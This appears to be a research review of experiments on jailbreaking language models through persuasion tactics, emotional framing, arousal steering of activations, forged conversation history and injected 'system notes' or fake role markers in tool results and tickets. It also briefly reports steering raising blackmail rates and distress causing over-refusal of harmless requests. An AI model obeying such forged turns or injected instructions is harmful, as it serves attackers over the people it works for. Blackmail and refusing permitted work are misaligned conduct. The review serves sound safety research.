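The same research group had reported much larger effects a year earlier. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that does not reason before it answers. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug, and rated each reply as compliance or refusal. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, according to the group's 2026 account, or from 33.3% to 72.0% in the first version of *Call Me A Jerk*.

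The commitment technique produced compliance in every conversation. The model insulted the user in all 1,000 conversations in which it had already used a milder insult, compared with 18.8% of those in which the request came without preparation. Compliance with the drug request rose from 0.7% to 100% when a question about a harmless substance came first.

The authority messages in this study resemble a claimed history because, in both versions, the user reported that someone else had said the model would help. When that person knew nothing about AI, the model explained how to make the drug 4.7% of the time, only slightly more often than in response to the bare question. When the person was a famous AI developer, it did so 95.2% of the time. For this request, the supposed source of the assurance seems to have mattered much more than the assurance itself. The model gave the insult 18.8% of the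 time in response to the bare request, 31.9% after an assurance from the person who knew nothing about AI, and 72.4% after one from the developer.

The control messages varied even more than those in the later study. The control for liking was a request for the drug that began with a compliment to humanity and a polite introduction, but no praise for the model. It succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.6% when the researchers praised the model instead. An ordinary polite opening had apparently weakened the model's refusals as much as commitment did, so flattery could hardly raise the success rate further.

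The results also depended on the request and the model. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, the average gain fell to 28 points. They then tried the larger GPT-4o in a pilot with 49 combinations of request and principle. The model always complied without persuasion in 12 of these, and never complied with or without persuasion in 10. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

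The gain was 16 points in the 2026 experiment, less than half the 39 points in the first. The researchers think reasoning models are more resistant, and they point out that an insult is an easier request. Both explanations are plausible, but the models, requests, messages and rating scale all changed between the studies, so the difference in gains is a poor measure of how much models have improved.

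### Asking for less after a refusal

In August 2026 Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main experiment used 60 small requests, each asking for one negative opinion about a real institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Models often decline such questions because they would be guessing. Each request also had a larger version. In the advertising example, it told the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed.

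Every conversation ended with the same small request, and only what came before it changed. In the "cold" condition, nothing came before it. In the door-in-the-face condition, the model first received the larger request and replied to it. In the warm-up condition, it first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer. In the unrelated-refusal condition, it first received a large request on a different topic. Jordan ran each condition ten times for every model and request. Two judge models from other companies rated the answers, and a reply counted as compliance only if both agreed.

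| Model | Cold | After a harmless question | After the larger request | Larger request minus cold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
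| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The technique worked on four Anthropic models and backfired on three others, including the fifth Anthropic model. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from similar rates (29.3% and 24.7%) but moved in opposite directions.

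A friendly, harmless exchange on the same topic lowered compliance with the next request on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The drop was statistically significant on seven of them. The other two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, already complied so rarely that their rates could not fall much. Continuity therefore does not always help an attacker.

Jordan and Meincke and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-5 mini but found opposite effects. An earlier answer raised the share of non-refusals by 33 points in Meincke and colleagues' experiment, but lowered compliance by 34.5 points in Jordan's. Meincke and colleagues first asked for the same kind of help as in the final request, but about an easier substance, while Jordan first asked for neutral facts and then for a damaging opinion. An earlier answer may increase compliance only when it sets a precedent for the next request, though neither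 experiment tested this directly.

The effect of the harmless question depended on the request as well as the model. Jordan also used requests from public benchmarks, and with those a warm-up question made no difference or slightly raised compliance. The final requests contained no connecting words, so the experiment doesn't show whether a phrase such as "finish it as agreed" would have raised compliance.

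Earlier turns do not always make a model more compliant. An independent researcher tested whether eight models would invent facts about fictional places under a system message that ordered them never to refuse. The models resisted in 53.7% of trials when the question opened the conversation, and in 54.3% when it followed three ordinary questions and answers. This null result is a reason not to assume that compliance builds up in every kind of conversation. It doesn't rule this out in jailbreaks, because inventing a fact is a different failure from giving harmful help, and the order not to refuse may already have had its full effect.

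### Concessions and usable answers

The unrelated-refusal condition separates the effect of a concession from the effect of having just refused something. All nine models complied more often after the larger version of the same request than after a large request on another topic. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points and was significant on seven models. Scaling down a request seems to increase compliance on most models.

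The models differed much more in how they reacted to an earlier refusal. A large request on another topic raised later compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 points on Opus 4.5. On five other models it lowered compliance by 11.8 to 30.5 points, and on most of them the concession did not make up for the drop.

Opus 5 refused the larger request outright in 57.5% of conversations, and in many of the others it supplied part of the ranking. It complied with the small request 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal, compared with at least 97% otherwise. Some of its gain therefore came from conversations that were closer to foot-in-the-door, in which a partial answer came before the small request. Jordan still found a gain of 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting, after excluding those conversations.

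The results were less favourable to an attacker when Jordan tested requests from ten public benchmarks. Jordan used requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and excluded clearly harmful ones. Most of the refused benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Door-in-the-face produced no significant gain on any of the six models. Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than when asked directly, but with only 30 requests that drop could be chance.

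Jordan then rewrote 265 of the refused requests to ask for an explanation of the topic instead of usable material. The models answered 263 of the new versions every time. Rewriting a request this way was far more effective at getting an answer than starting with a larger request, but it left the user without the usable material.

### The "parahuman" interpretation

Meincke and colleagues call language models "parahuman" because they behave as if they had human motives although they lack human experience. They suggest that models learn this from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep commitments. People who rate answers during later training may reinforce this behaviour by rewarding politeness and cooperation. The researchers acknowledge they don't know exactly why persuasion works. They told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something after hearing that people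 in a survey favoured it, but that hearing the same about AIs in a survey has no effect.

The evidence supports a modest version of this idea. Small social details changed how often models from three companies complied, in the direction expected from human psychology. Meincke and colleagues go further and call the susceptibility a durable property of large language models. However, their three models all come from their makers' smaller and cheaper lines, and Jordan's results show that generalising is risky even within one company. The same sequence of requests moved two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, in opposite directions.

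The door-in-the-face effect can also reverse in humans, but usually for identifiable reasons, such as a delay between requests or an excessive opening request. Jordan's conversations had no delay. The opening demand to call dissenters brainwashed was arguably excessive, but every model received it, so it can't by itself explain why some models complied more and others less.

Other details of the human findings did not carry over. In people, the technique works better when the request serves a good cause. In a preliminary check, Jordan gave Haiku 4.5 matched requests that differed only in who would benefit. It refused 74.8% of those that would help others and 76.5% of those that would help the user, a difference well within chance. Effect sizes also differed from those in humans. Meincke and colleagues (2025) noted that their effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social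 science experiments.

People also resist persuasion when they recognise it, and Meincke and colleagues saw signs of this in their models' reasoning. Such recognition does not seem to explain the reversals in Jordan's experiment, because none of the 5,400 final replies in the door-in-the-face condition mentioned a persuasion tactic. A model could still have recognised one without mentioning it.

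## Experiments on emotional language alone

In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, a sister's request differed from a stranger's in both its warmth and who was asking, so the gain can't be attributed to emotion alone. In 2026 three groups tried to isolate the effect of emotion, and their results seem to conflict. Frightening stories made models slightly more likely to answer harmful requests, while statements of distress made them more likely to refuse harmless ones. When researchers altered the models' internal activations instead, the result depended on which aspect of emotion they changed.

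*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports mostly small changes in accuracy when an emotional sentence came before questions on subjects such as medicine and reading comprehension. More intense wording added little, and the effects were clearest in tasks about social situations. Refusals could be more sensitive than accuracy on ordinary tasks, because a small influence can change the response of a model that is close to declining.

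### Anxiety scores

The idea of putting a model into an emotional state comes from psychology, where experimenters frighten or calm volunteers and then measure what changes. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave 12 models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire and kept the six whose answers stayed stable when the options were reordered or the questions rephrased. They then put a short text before each question, either describing something that causes anxiety or stating a neutral fact. All six models scored higher on anxiety after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. The scores only reflect the answers a model picks and do not show that it feels anything.

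The same texts also changed how the models answered ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias. One question described a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi and asked which of them was uncomfortable with the phone, but didn't contain the answer. Anxious and neutral texts both made biased answers more common than no text did, by about the same amount. Anxiety made a difference only in that texts which produced higher questionnaire scores also produced slightly more bias.

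In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) used traumatic stories instead. According to UZH News' *ChatGPT on the Couch?*, these more than doubled GPT-4's anxiety score, while a vacuum cleaner manual did not raise it. Calming exercises inserted into the chat history lowered the score, though not to its original level. A higher anxiety score does not mean that a model will give harmful help, and the next experiment used the same stories to test whether it would.

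### Frightening stories in the system message

Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *FreakOut-LLM*, gave ten models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. In most conditions, they put a text of about 200 tokens before the request, in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions. They used no other jailbreak technique. The five stress texts were first-person stories about events such as a hurricane, a home invasion and a highway collision. The six relaxation texts described scenes such as a tropical beach, and the two neutral texts were about a two-chamber legislature and a vacuum cleaner.

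Another model judged whether each reply gave harmful help, without seeing the text in the system message.

| System message | Replies | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 1.81% |
| Neutral text | 10,400 | 1.58% |
| Relaxation text | 31,200 | 1.61% |
| Stress story | 26,000 | 2.61% |

Stress stories raised the success rate by 65.2% relative to the neutral texts (the figure in the paper's abstract), or about one more success per hundred requests. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 1.67 times as high after a stress story as after a neutral text. Relaxation made no detectable difference. Compared with an empty system message, stress produced a smaller increase of 0.8 percentage points.

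Five of the ten models had a statistically significant increase. The largest was on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, whose rate tripled from 1.25% to 3.77%. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6.44% to 8.69%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini rose by only 0.23 and 0.08 percentage points, and Microsoft's Phi-4 fell by 0.04 points. The models that changed little started with very low rates, so they may have been resistant to the stories, or too far from complying for a small effect to change the rate.

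The researchers report that the overall difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). That calculation treats every reply as independent, but the replies come from the same 520 requests, five stress stories and two neutral texts, so the result is less certain than it appears. However, all five stories outperformed both neutral texts of the same length on the five open-weight models, which supports the result.

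It is harder to tell whether the emotion was responsible. Several of the stories describe violence, which might make a violent request seem to fit the conversation. The collision and hurricane stories also raised the success rate on the open-weight models, to about 3.7% and 3.5%, so violent content can't be the only cause. But the neutral texts were explanations rather than stories, and none of the conditions described a frightening event in a detached tone. A police report of the home invasion, for example, would have described the same danger with much less fear.

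Kuznetsov and colleagues also gave the open-weight models five psychological questionnaires. Texts that produced more distressed answers generally had higher attack success rates, with absolute correlations of at least 0.70. Much of this reflects the difference between the five stress stories and the other texts, and the pattern does not hold among the stress stories alone. The story labelled "military" produced the highest average score on all four questionnaires that measure distress, but had the lowest success rate of the five. If a general state of distress weakened refusals, that story should have had the highest success rate.

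Ordinary users can't write system messages, although Kaya and colleagues found seven website plugins that accepted forged ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a model responds to a customer who types a desperate message.

### Distress in the user's message

In *EmoRSS* (November 2026), Miao, Ma and colleagues tested a situation much closer to the bereaved customer's. They used 512 requests from four public test sets, half of them harmless and half harmful. Each request had two versions that differed only in the opening statement. One began with a first-person statement of distress, such as a stomach knotted with anxiety, and the other with a calm statement with the same structure. A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed statements 2.73 points higher for distress than the calm ones on a five-point scale.

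The researchers developed their methods on half of the requests and tested each of two models on the other half, which contained 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen3-8B and from 18.23% to 21.35% on Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages give equal weight to three test sets of different sizes. The number of refusals rose from 8 to 27 on Qwen3-8B and from 22 to 25 on Llama. Three extra refusals could easily be chance, so the evidence for an effect comes almost entirely from Qwen3-8B.

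Even on that model, the counting method probably exaggerated the rise. An automatic counter recorded a refusal whenever a reply opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", but sympathetic replies to someone in distress often open that way and then answer the question. Miao and colleagues sorted Qwen3-8B's replies to the distressed versions of the harmless requests into hand-defined categories and found 110 real answers, 10 replies that offered sympathy without an answer, and 8 outright refusals. The counter had recorded 27 refusals among the same replies, so at least nine of those were real answers. They did not sort the replies to the calm versions this way, so the true size of the increase is unknown.

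The failure became more common when the distress was part of the request itself. The researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite the distressed requests so that the feeling no longer had its own sentence. Outright refusals became rare, at 7 of 124 harmless requests on Llama and 2 on Qwen3-8B, but another 34 and 36 replies offered sympathy and ignored the question. The customer with the kettle, for example, would get condolences about the funeral but no answer about the refund. In total, each model left about a third of the requests unanswered, compared with 23% and 14% when the distress came in a separate opening statement.

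Distress barely changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Llama answered none of the 128 requests in either version, while Qwen3-8B answered none of the calm versions and one of the distressed ones. This is consistent with the small effect of the stress stories, which raised Qwen3-8B's compliance by 2.5 percentage points. An effect of that size would add only about three successes in 128 attempts, and the sample is too small to distinguish that from no effect.

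### Measuring a shift towards refusal

Miao and colleagues also looked inside the models for a change that a count of replies might miss. At the last position of the input, just before a model produces its first word, they recorded its activations. They trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether the model would answer or refuse a calm request. The classifier supplied a direction, *w*, that separates the two outcomes. A request with activations *h* then has a refusal score

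*q* = (*w* · *h*) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of *w* · *h* across calm requests. Subtracting the calm version's score from the distressed version's gives the shift caused by the opening statement. A shift of +1 would move a request one standard deviation towards refusal.

When the user expressed distress, harmless requests moved towards refusal by an average of 0.16 on Llama and 0.21 on Qwen3-8B, while harmful ones moved by −0.04 and +0.01. These averages include requests whose outcome did not change, so they are better evidence than the count of successes that a user's distress barely moves harmful requests towards or away from refusal.

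To test whether the shift causes refusals, the researchers subtracted an estimate of the part carried by 32 internal features related to refusal as the model processed each distressed request. The refusal rate for harmless requests fell by 4.17 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 0.52 on Llama. Subtracting a random change of the same size lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 1.57 points. The shift therefore seems to explain only a minority of the extra refusals. Multiplying the subtraction by 10 on Qwen3-8B and 20 on Llama lowered the refusal rate to 7.29% on both models, but Qwen3-8B then answered 2.08% of harmful requests, up from 0.52%.

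### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to activated. Fear and anger are unpleasant and high in arousal, while sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, and relief is pleasant but calmer. In 1980 James Russell arranged emotions around a circle defined by these two scales.

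Language models contain a similar arrangement. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used 211,225 short texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged a model's activations over the matching texts and subtracted the average for neutral texts. This gave an emotion vector, a direction in activation space that represents the emotion. They then asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word, and found the two directions among these vectors that best matched its ratings.

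The experiments changed the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a direction to its activations while it runs. If *a* is the arousal direction, steering replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*a*, where α sets the strength. A positive α raises arousal and a negative one lowers it, without changing the words of the request.

On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 86.5% of the time without steering. Steering toward higher arousal cut this to 82.5% at a strength of 0.10, 59.5% at 0.30, and about 5% at 0.45. The last figure overstates the danger, because 29–71% of the replies under arousal steering at that strength were degraded, and a garbled reply is no use to an attacker even though it isn't a refusal. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2% of replies were degraded. Steering toward lower arousal made the model refuse more, including harmless requests,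 with refusals on one test set rising from 8% to 86%. Steering in random directions changed refusal rates by no more than 2–3 percentage points.

Two Qwen models needed about seven times as much steering as Llama for comparable shifts. At the strongest setting, both still refused 67% of HarmBench requests, down from 89.5%. Less than 1% of the larger model's output was degraded, so its 22.5-point drop in refusals is more convincing evidence than Llama's near-total loss of refusals.

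Sun and colleagues propose that arousal acts through typical opening words. Of Llama's refusals, 83.4% began with "I", usually as part of "I can't", compared with 4.6% of its helpful replies, which more often began with words such as "Here". The researchers added up the model's probabilities for each group of words and took the log-odds:

log *P*(refusal words) − log *P*(compliance words)

Raising arousal to a strength of 0.30 lowered the natural log of the ratio of refusal to compliance openings by 5.63 on average, about a 280-fold fall in the ratio. The proposed explanation is that emotion makes the model more likely to open with "Here" and less likely to open with "I can't", and that the rest of the reply follows from the opening.

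The researchers fixed the model's scores for 21 such words at their initial values throughout the reply. Refusal fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while doing the same to 21 random words changed nothing. This shows that Llama's refusals depend on its usual refusal vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that emotion works through that vocabulary, because almost anything that affects refusal would also change the odds of refusal words. The researchers do not claim that this is the only mechanism.

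### Emotion representations in Claude

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found emotion representations in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. The main axes of these representations again resemble valence and arousal. Steering the representations affected other behaviour as well as refusals. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that steering towards desperation raised the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%.

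There is some doubt about what these representations contain. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that the same procedure, applied to simple word vectors that record only which words tend to appear near each other, reproduced most of the evidence that a model represents emotion concepts. A man who has lost his job and faces arrest can be identified as desperate from the surrounding vocabulary alone. Steering along these directions still changes a model's behaviour, but if they reflect only vocabulary, the change might owe less to emotion than their name suggests.

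### Why the results seem to conflict

Miao and colleagues defined distress as unpleasant and high in arousal when they wrote their statements. Their distressed users met more refusals, the opposite of what we would expect if raising arousal made a model refuse less.

| Experiment | Where the emotion was | Whose emotion it was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuznetsov and colleagues, stress stories | System message | The narrator's | Slightly more answers to harmful requests |
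| Miao and colleagues, distress | User's message | The user's | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Sun and colleagues, bad news | Before the request | The reader's | More refusals |
| Sun and colleagues, arousal steering | The model's activations | No particular person's | Fewer refusals |

The choice of models can't explain the pattern, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B appear in all three studies. Differences in measurement could explain more. With no emotion added, Llama answered 7.12% of the harmful requests in Kuznetsov and colleagues' experiment and none of those in Miao and colleagues', and it failed to refuse 13.5% in Sun and colleagues'. These gaps are much larger than the one-point effect of the stress stories. Half of Miao and colleagues' harmful requests came from HarmBench, the set that Sun and colleagues used. The studies used different judges, and some counted harmful answers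 while others counted refusals. Kuznetsov and colleagues tested no harmless requests, so both prompting results could be correct. The same frightening text might make a model a little worse at handling both harmful and harmless requests.

The contrast between prompting and steering is harder to dismiss because Sun and colleagues found it within a single study. Besides steering, they tested 15 short pieces of bad news addressed to the reader, such as a friend's illness. These lowered the arousal measured inside the model, and the one with the largest effect raised refusal by 30%. Text that would upset a person can therefore move a model in the direction that was associated with more refusals under steering. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, a 2026 study of Google's Gemma, offers a possible reason. It found "tormented" among the low-arousal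 states, next to "depressed", and "nervous" among the high-arousal ones. Miao and colleagues' statements might also have lowered arousal inside the model, however human readers would rate them, but nobody has measured them on Sun and colleagues' axis.

When Sun and colleagues added any of six individual emotion vectors to Llama at a strength of 0.30, its refusals on HarmBench rose from 86.5% to between 92.5% and 98.5%. The six included fear and excitement, which the model had rated as highly arousing. Each vector is the difference between emotional and neutral text, so it contains whatever all emotional text has in common. The method for finding the arousal axis removes that common part and keeps only the differences between emotions. Another possible explanation, therefore, is that emotional text in general makes a model more cautious, but high-arousal text does so less than low-arousal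 text. An anxious user would meet more refusals than a calm one, but fewer than a despairing one. This would reconcile the steering and prompting results, but it has not been tested.

Steering also has side effects that a sentence in a prompt may not have. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering for unrelated purposes can change how often jailbreaks succeed and increase false refusals, partly because the added directions interfere with refusal. Sun and colleagues' random directions control well for general disturbance to the model, but not for a steering direction that overlaps with refusal for reasons unrelated to emotion.

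It may also matter whose emotion it is. A user's anxiety gives a model a reason to be cautious with the user, and in one of Miao and colleagues' examples Llama refused a harmless writing task and suggested a mental health professional. A first-person story in the system message doesn't present an anxious user. The model may play the narrator instead, and playing a character may itself weaken refusals. Claude's separate representations for the two parties make this distinction plausible. Sun and colleagues' results count against it, because refusals rose even though the bad news concerned the reader's own life. But their prefixes were single sentences, while the stress stories were long and appeared in the system message, which has the most authority.

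### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations on the two models that all three groups used by writing one set of frightening accounts and changing a single feature at a time. Each account would appear either in the system message or at the start of the user's message, and would describe something that had happened either to the user or to the model. Each would also have a detached version, which described the same events without expressing fear, and an equally unpleasant but subdued version, which expressed despair instead of panic. The same harmful and harmless requests would follow every version.

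If placement matters, moving an account from the system message to the user's message should change the result even when the person in it stays the same. If ownership matters, changing that person should have an effect in either position. A difference between the fearful and detached versions would show that emotion has an effect beyond that of the events themselves, and a difference between panic and despair would point to arousal. The researchers would also record where each text falls on the arousal axis, then subtract the arousal component without changing the words. If the text works through arousal, its effect should shrink.

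The experiment would need about 3,000 independent requests per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.58% to 2.61% at the usual significance level. Borderline requests, like those Meincke and colleagues chose, would need fewer trials because the rate could change more. Testing every request in every condition would also help, because some requests are much easier to refuse than others. *Sticks and Stones* describes such a design for emotional wording and accuracy, with 28,000 trials on five models and hypotheses fixed in advance. For refusals, the judges would also need to distinguish apologies followed by an answer from apologies given instead of one.

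## Experiments with forged conversation history

False conversation history can influence a chat model in at least three ways. It can make the model accept a false claim as true, treat an action as already authorised, or continue a pattern it seems to have begun. In the shop, a forged assistant message might state that customers have 60 days to return a kettle, report that a manager has approved this refund, or show the assistant granting two other late refunds. Each could lead to a refund for a different reason, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

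### The same false claim under different labels

False facts are the easiest of the three to test, because a researcher can keep the claim fixed and change only how it is presented. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) did this in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, using 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Before each question, they put a statement that a particular wrong option was the answer. They varied only the word in front of this statement and counted how often the model chose that option.

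| Model | Correct answers without the false statement | Chose the false answer: no label | Labelled "Instruction" | Labelled "Example" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

The researchers also tried other labels, such as "Reference" and "Note". Adoption of the false answer differed by 56 to 84 percentage points between each model's most and least effective labels. GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly on its own but gave the false answer to 95.6% under the label "Instruction", so it must have switched from a correct answer to the false one on at least 81% of all questions.

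Most of the difference comes from the label "Example", which lowered adoption by 39 to 61 points compared with no label, while "Instruction" raised it by only 12 to 30. Llama-3-8B adopted the false answer most often (88.4%) when the label was "Zorple", a word the researchers made up. The models seem to have accepted the claim by default and discounted it when the label marked it as an illustration.

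A model that picks the false answer under "Instruction" may be obeying an order without believing the claim. But GPT-5.5 still adopted 80.2% of the false answers under "Reference", which gives no order. The model was not just copying a letter, since it also adopted false answers when Zhu and colleagues removed the option letters and asked for a short phrase. In that test, adoption was 76.0% under "Reference", 52.6% under "Instruction" and 5.2% under "Example".

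The effect almost disappeared on arithmetic problems. GPT-5.5 never adopted the wrong answer from a supposed previous solution, presumably because it could calculate the right one. The shop's assistant cannot check an invented promise this way.

These labels were ordinary words in a prompt, not the markers that separate conversation turns. The experiment shows that how a model uses a claim can depend heavily on the claim's stated role, but it doesn't measure what happens when the claim appears as the model's own earlier message.

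### False facts in a conversation

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, did include such a message. They chose ten facts, such as "one plus one equals two", from mathematics, physics, history, chemistry and geography. Each conversation began with four questions that the model answered truthfully. At the fifth turn the researchers introduced a false version of the fact, using one of five framings, and then asked ten more questions. They ran each combination of fact and framing ten times per model. The table gives the share of replies from the fifth turn onwards that affirmed the false claim or built on it.

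| How the false claim was presented | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model's own earlier answer | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| As a reasoned argument | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| As a finding in a paper the user cited | 0.0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| As a verified source the system had retrieved | 0.0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| As an order to treat the claim as true | 0.0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

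The choice of model mattered as much as the framing. GPT-5.4 Mini never accepted a false claim in 500 conversations, while Gemini accepted the supposedly retrieved source more than four times as often as GLM did. Ordering the model to treat a claim as true worked best on both vulnerable models, but Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that a model that follows such an order may be complying rather than believing. The figure for the cited paper is also less reliable than it looks, because Gemini's adoption fell to zero when the researchers repeated that test on two of the facts with more randomness in the model's replies.

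Only the first row involves a forged turn, and it has the lowest rates. This is good evidence that an invented earlier answer seldom makes a model abandon a basic fact, but the forgery was weak. The researchers replaced only the model's fourth answer, so its first three, which were genuine and correct, still contradicted the false claim. In the next message, the user attributed the claim to the model's first response, although it appeared only in the fourth. The user then asked what would follow if the claim were true, and the judge did not count a purely hypothetical answer as acceptance.

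A shorter test suggests that the surrounding conversation helped the attack. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, from the same family as GPT-5.4 Mini, a history of only two turns and told it to reply with just the answer. When that history contained the false sum, the probability of the correct answer to one plus one fell from almost 100% to about 44%, and the model answered "1". It still answered correctly in the other four subjects.

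Gemini never returned to the correct fact in 26.1% of the conversations where it accepted a false claim at least once, compared with 5.5% for GLM. Of the conversations that did recover, more than 80% later relapsed. After the first acceptance, the record contained a genuine assistant message endorsing the false claim, much like the invented project histories that Mukkavalli observed. But the record also contained the original false claim, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the error persist.

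### Actions that seem to have been authorised

A model can't check a promise against independent knowledge, as it can a fact about arithmetic. The experiments closest to forging a promise forge the model's consent to answer a harmful question. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) fabricated an earlier exchange in which the model gave such consent, and reported that this simple method defeated the safeguards of a range of open and proprietary models.

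Wei and colleagues measured what forged consent added to other attacks, and their results were much less uniform. They began with a crude command to ignore instructions, which almost never worked alone. Adding forged consent raised the success rate from 1% to 83% on InternLM-7B and from 2% to 66% on Vicuna-7B. The rate stayed at 1% on Llama-3-8B and at zero on Llama-2-13B, and fell from 5% to 2% on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so some of the replies they counted may not have given any harmful help.

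Forged consent helped more consistently when added to a popular role-play jailbreak. Success rose by 10 to 13 percentage points on three of the five models, stayed at 97% on Gemma, and remained at zero on Llama-2-13B. The highest rates in the paper came from combining forged history with a method that disguises sensitive words. On Llama-3-8B, however, adding the history raised success by only 2 percentage points in the best version, from 84% to 86%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

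In 2026 another independent researcher published an informal test that included a refund tool, so the models could spend a shop's money as well as answer questions. Sixteen models each played a support agent that was allowed to issue refunds only when a customer's ticket justified one. Text inside the ticket asked for $500. The models issued the refund in 1 of 48 trials when the request was a polite aside, in 9 of 48 when it openly told them to ignore the refund policy, and in 24 of 48 when it was styled as a note from the system.

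The requested action was the same in all three versions, so the difference in results came from the wording. The models may have recognised the announced breach of policy more easily than the false official note. However, the note claimed current authority and did not cite a made-up earlier approval. None of these experiments tests a forged message in which a manager or the assistant has already approved a specific payment.

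### Patterns the model seems to have begun

A forged reply that shows a model consenting also gives it an example to follow, so the two effects are hard to separate. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of examples more directly by asking models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements about demographic groups. When the researchers added two forged replies to the history, both agreeing with statements on the same topic, the average agreement of one model, Vicuna, rose from 7% to 69%. The forged replies gave Vicuna neither new evidence about the groups nor permission to stereotype them, so the most natural explanation is that it was continuing the pattern.

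The researchers then put the forged exchange inside a single user message as a transcript. As a control, they sent the same text with blank spaces in place of the markers that separated the speakers. The transcripts got models to agree with statements they normally rejected, but the control had a notable effect on only one model, Vicuna-13B. For the others, the text apparently had to look like a conversation to have much effect.

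In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) placed a forged, mildly harmful reply in the conversation history and then asked the model to develop it further. The attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across eight models, compared with 48.5% when they sent only the opening question.

That gain of about 30 points could come from the pattern, the apparent consent, or the information in the forged reply. Another comparison in the same paper is evidence against consent as the cause. When Miao, Li and colleagues replaced the forged reply with a bare agreement to help, success averaged 40.5%, lower than with no forged history. But the follow-up question was meant to build on a full reply, so a bare agreement may have left it with little to refer to.

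Meng, Zhang and colleagues' (2025) Dialogue Injection Attack combines a forged turn with a continuity cue. It puts affirmative replies in the conversation history and follows them with a short prompt to continue. They designed it to raise the success rate of jailbreaks, but a higher rate would not show which of the two elements caused the increase.

In *CHASE*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which an easily manipulated model had given harmful answers and presented them to a more resistant model as its own history. They reported that this attack succeeded more often and used less computation than eight competing attacks. But the final message also told the model it was not allowed to refuse, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the false history.

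Hao and colleagues attribute the effect to models' tendency to stay consistent with what they appear to have said. This fits their results, but the transferred conversations also contained relevant harmful material, which a model might have used regardless of who wrote it.

### Forged role markers and the size of the model

The researcher who tested the refund tool ran more than 4,000 trials across 42 models. In the main experiment, a model used a tool to look up the answer to a user's question, such as the weather in Boston. The tool's result ended with an instruction to ignore the question and output a fixed phrase. In some trials, fake role markers surrounded the instruction so that it looked like a new message from the user.

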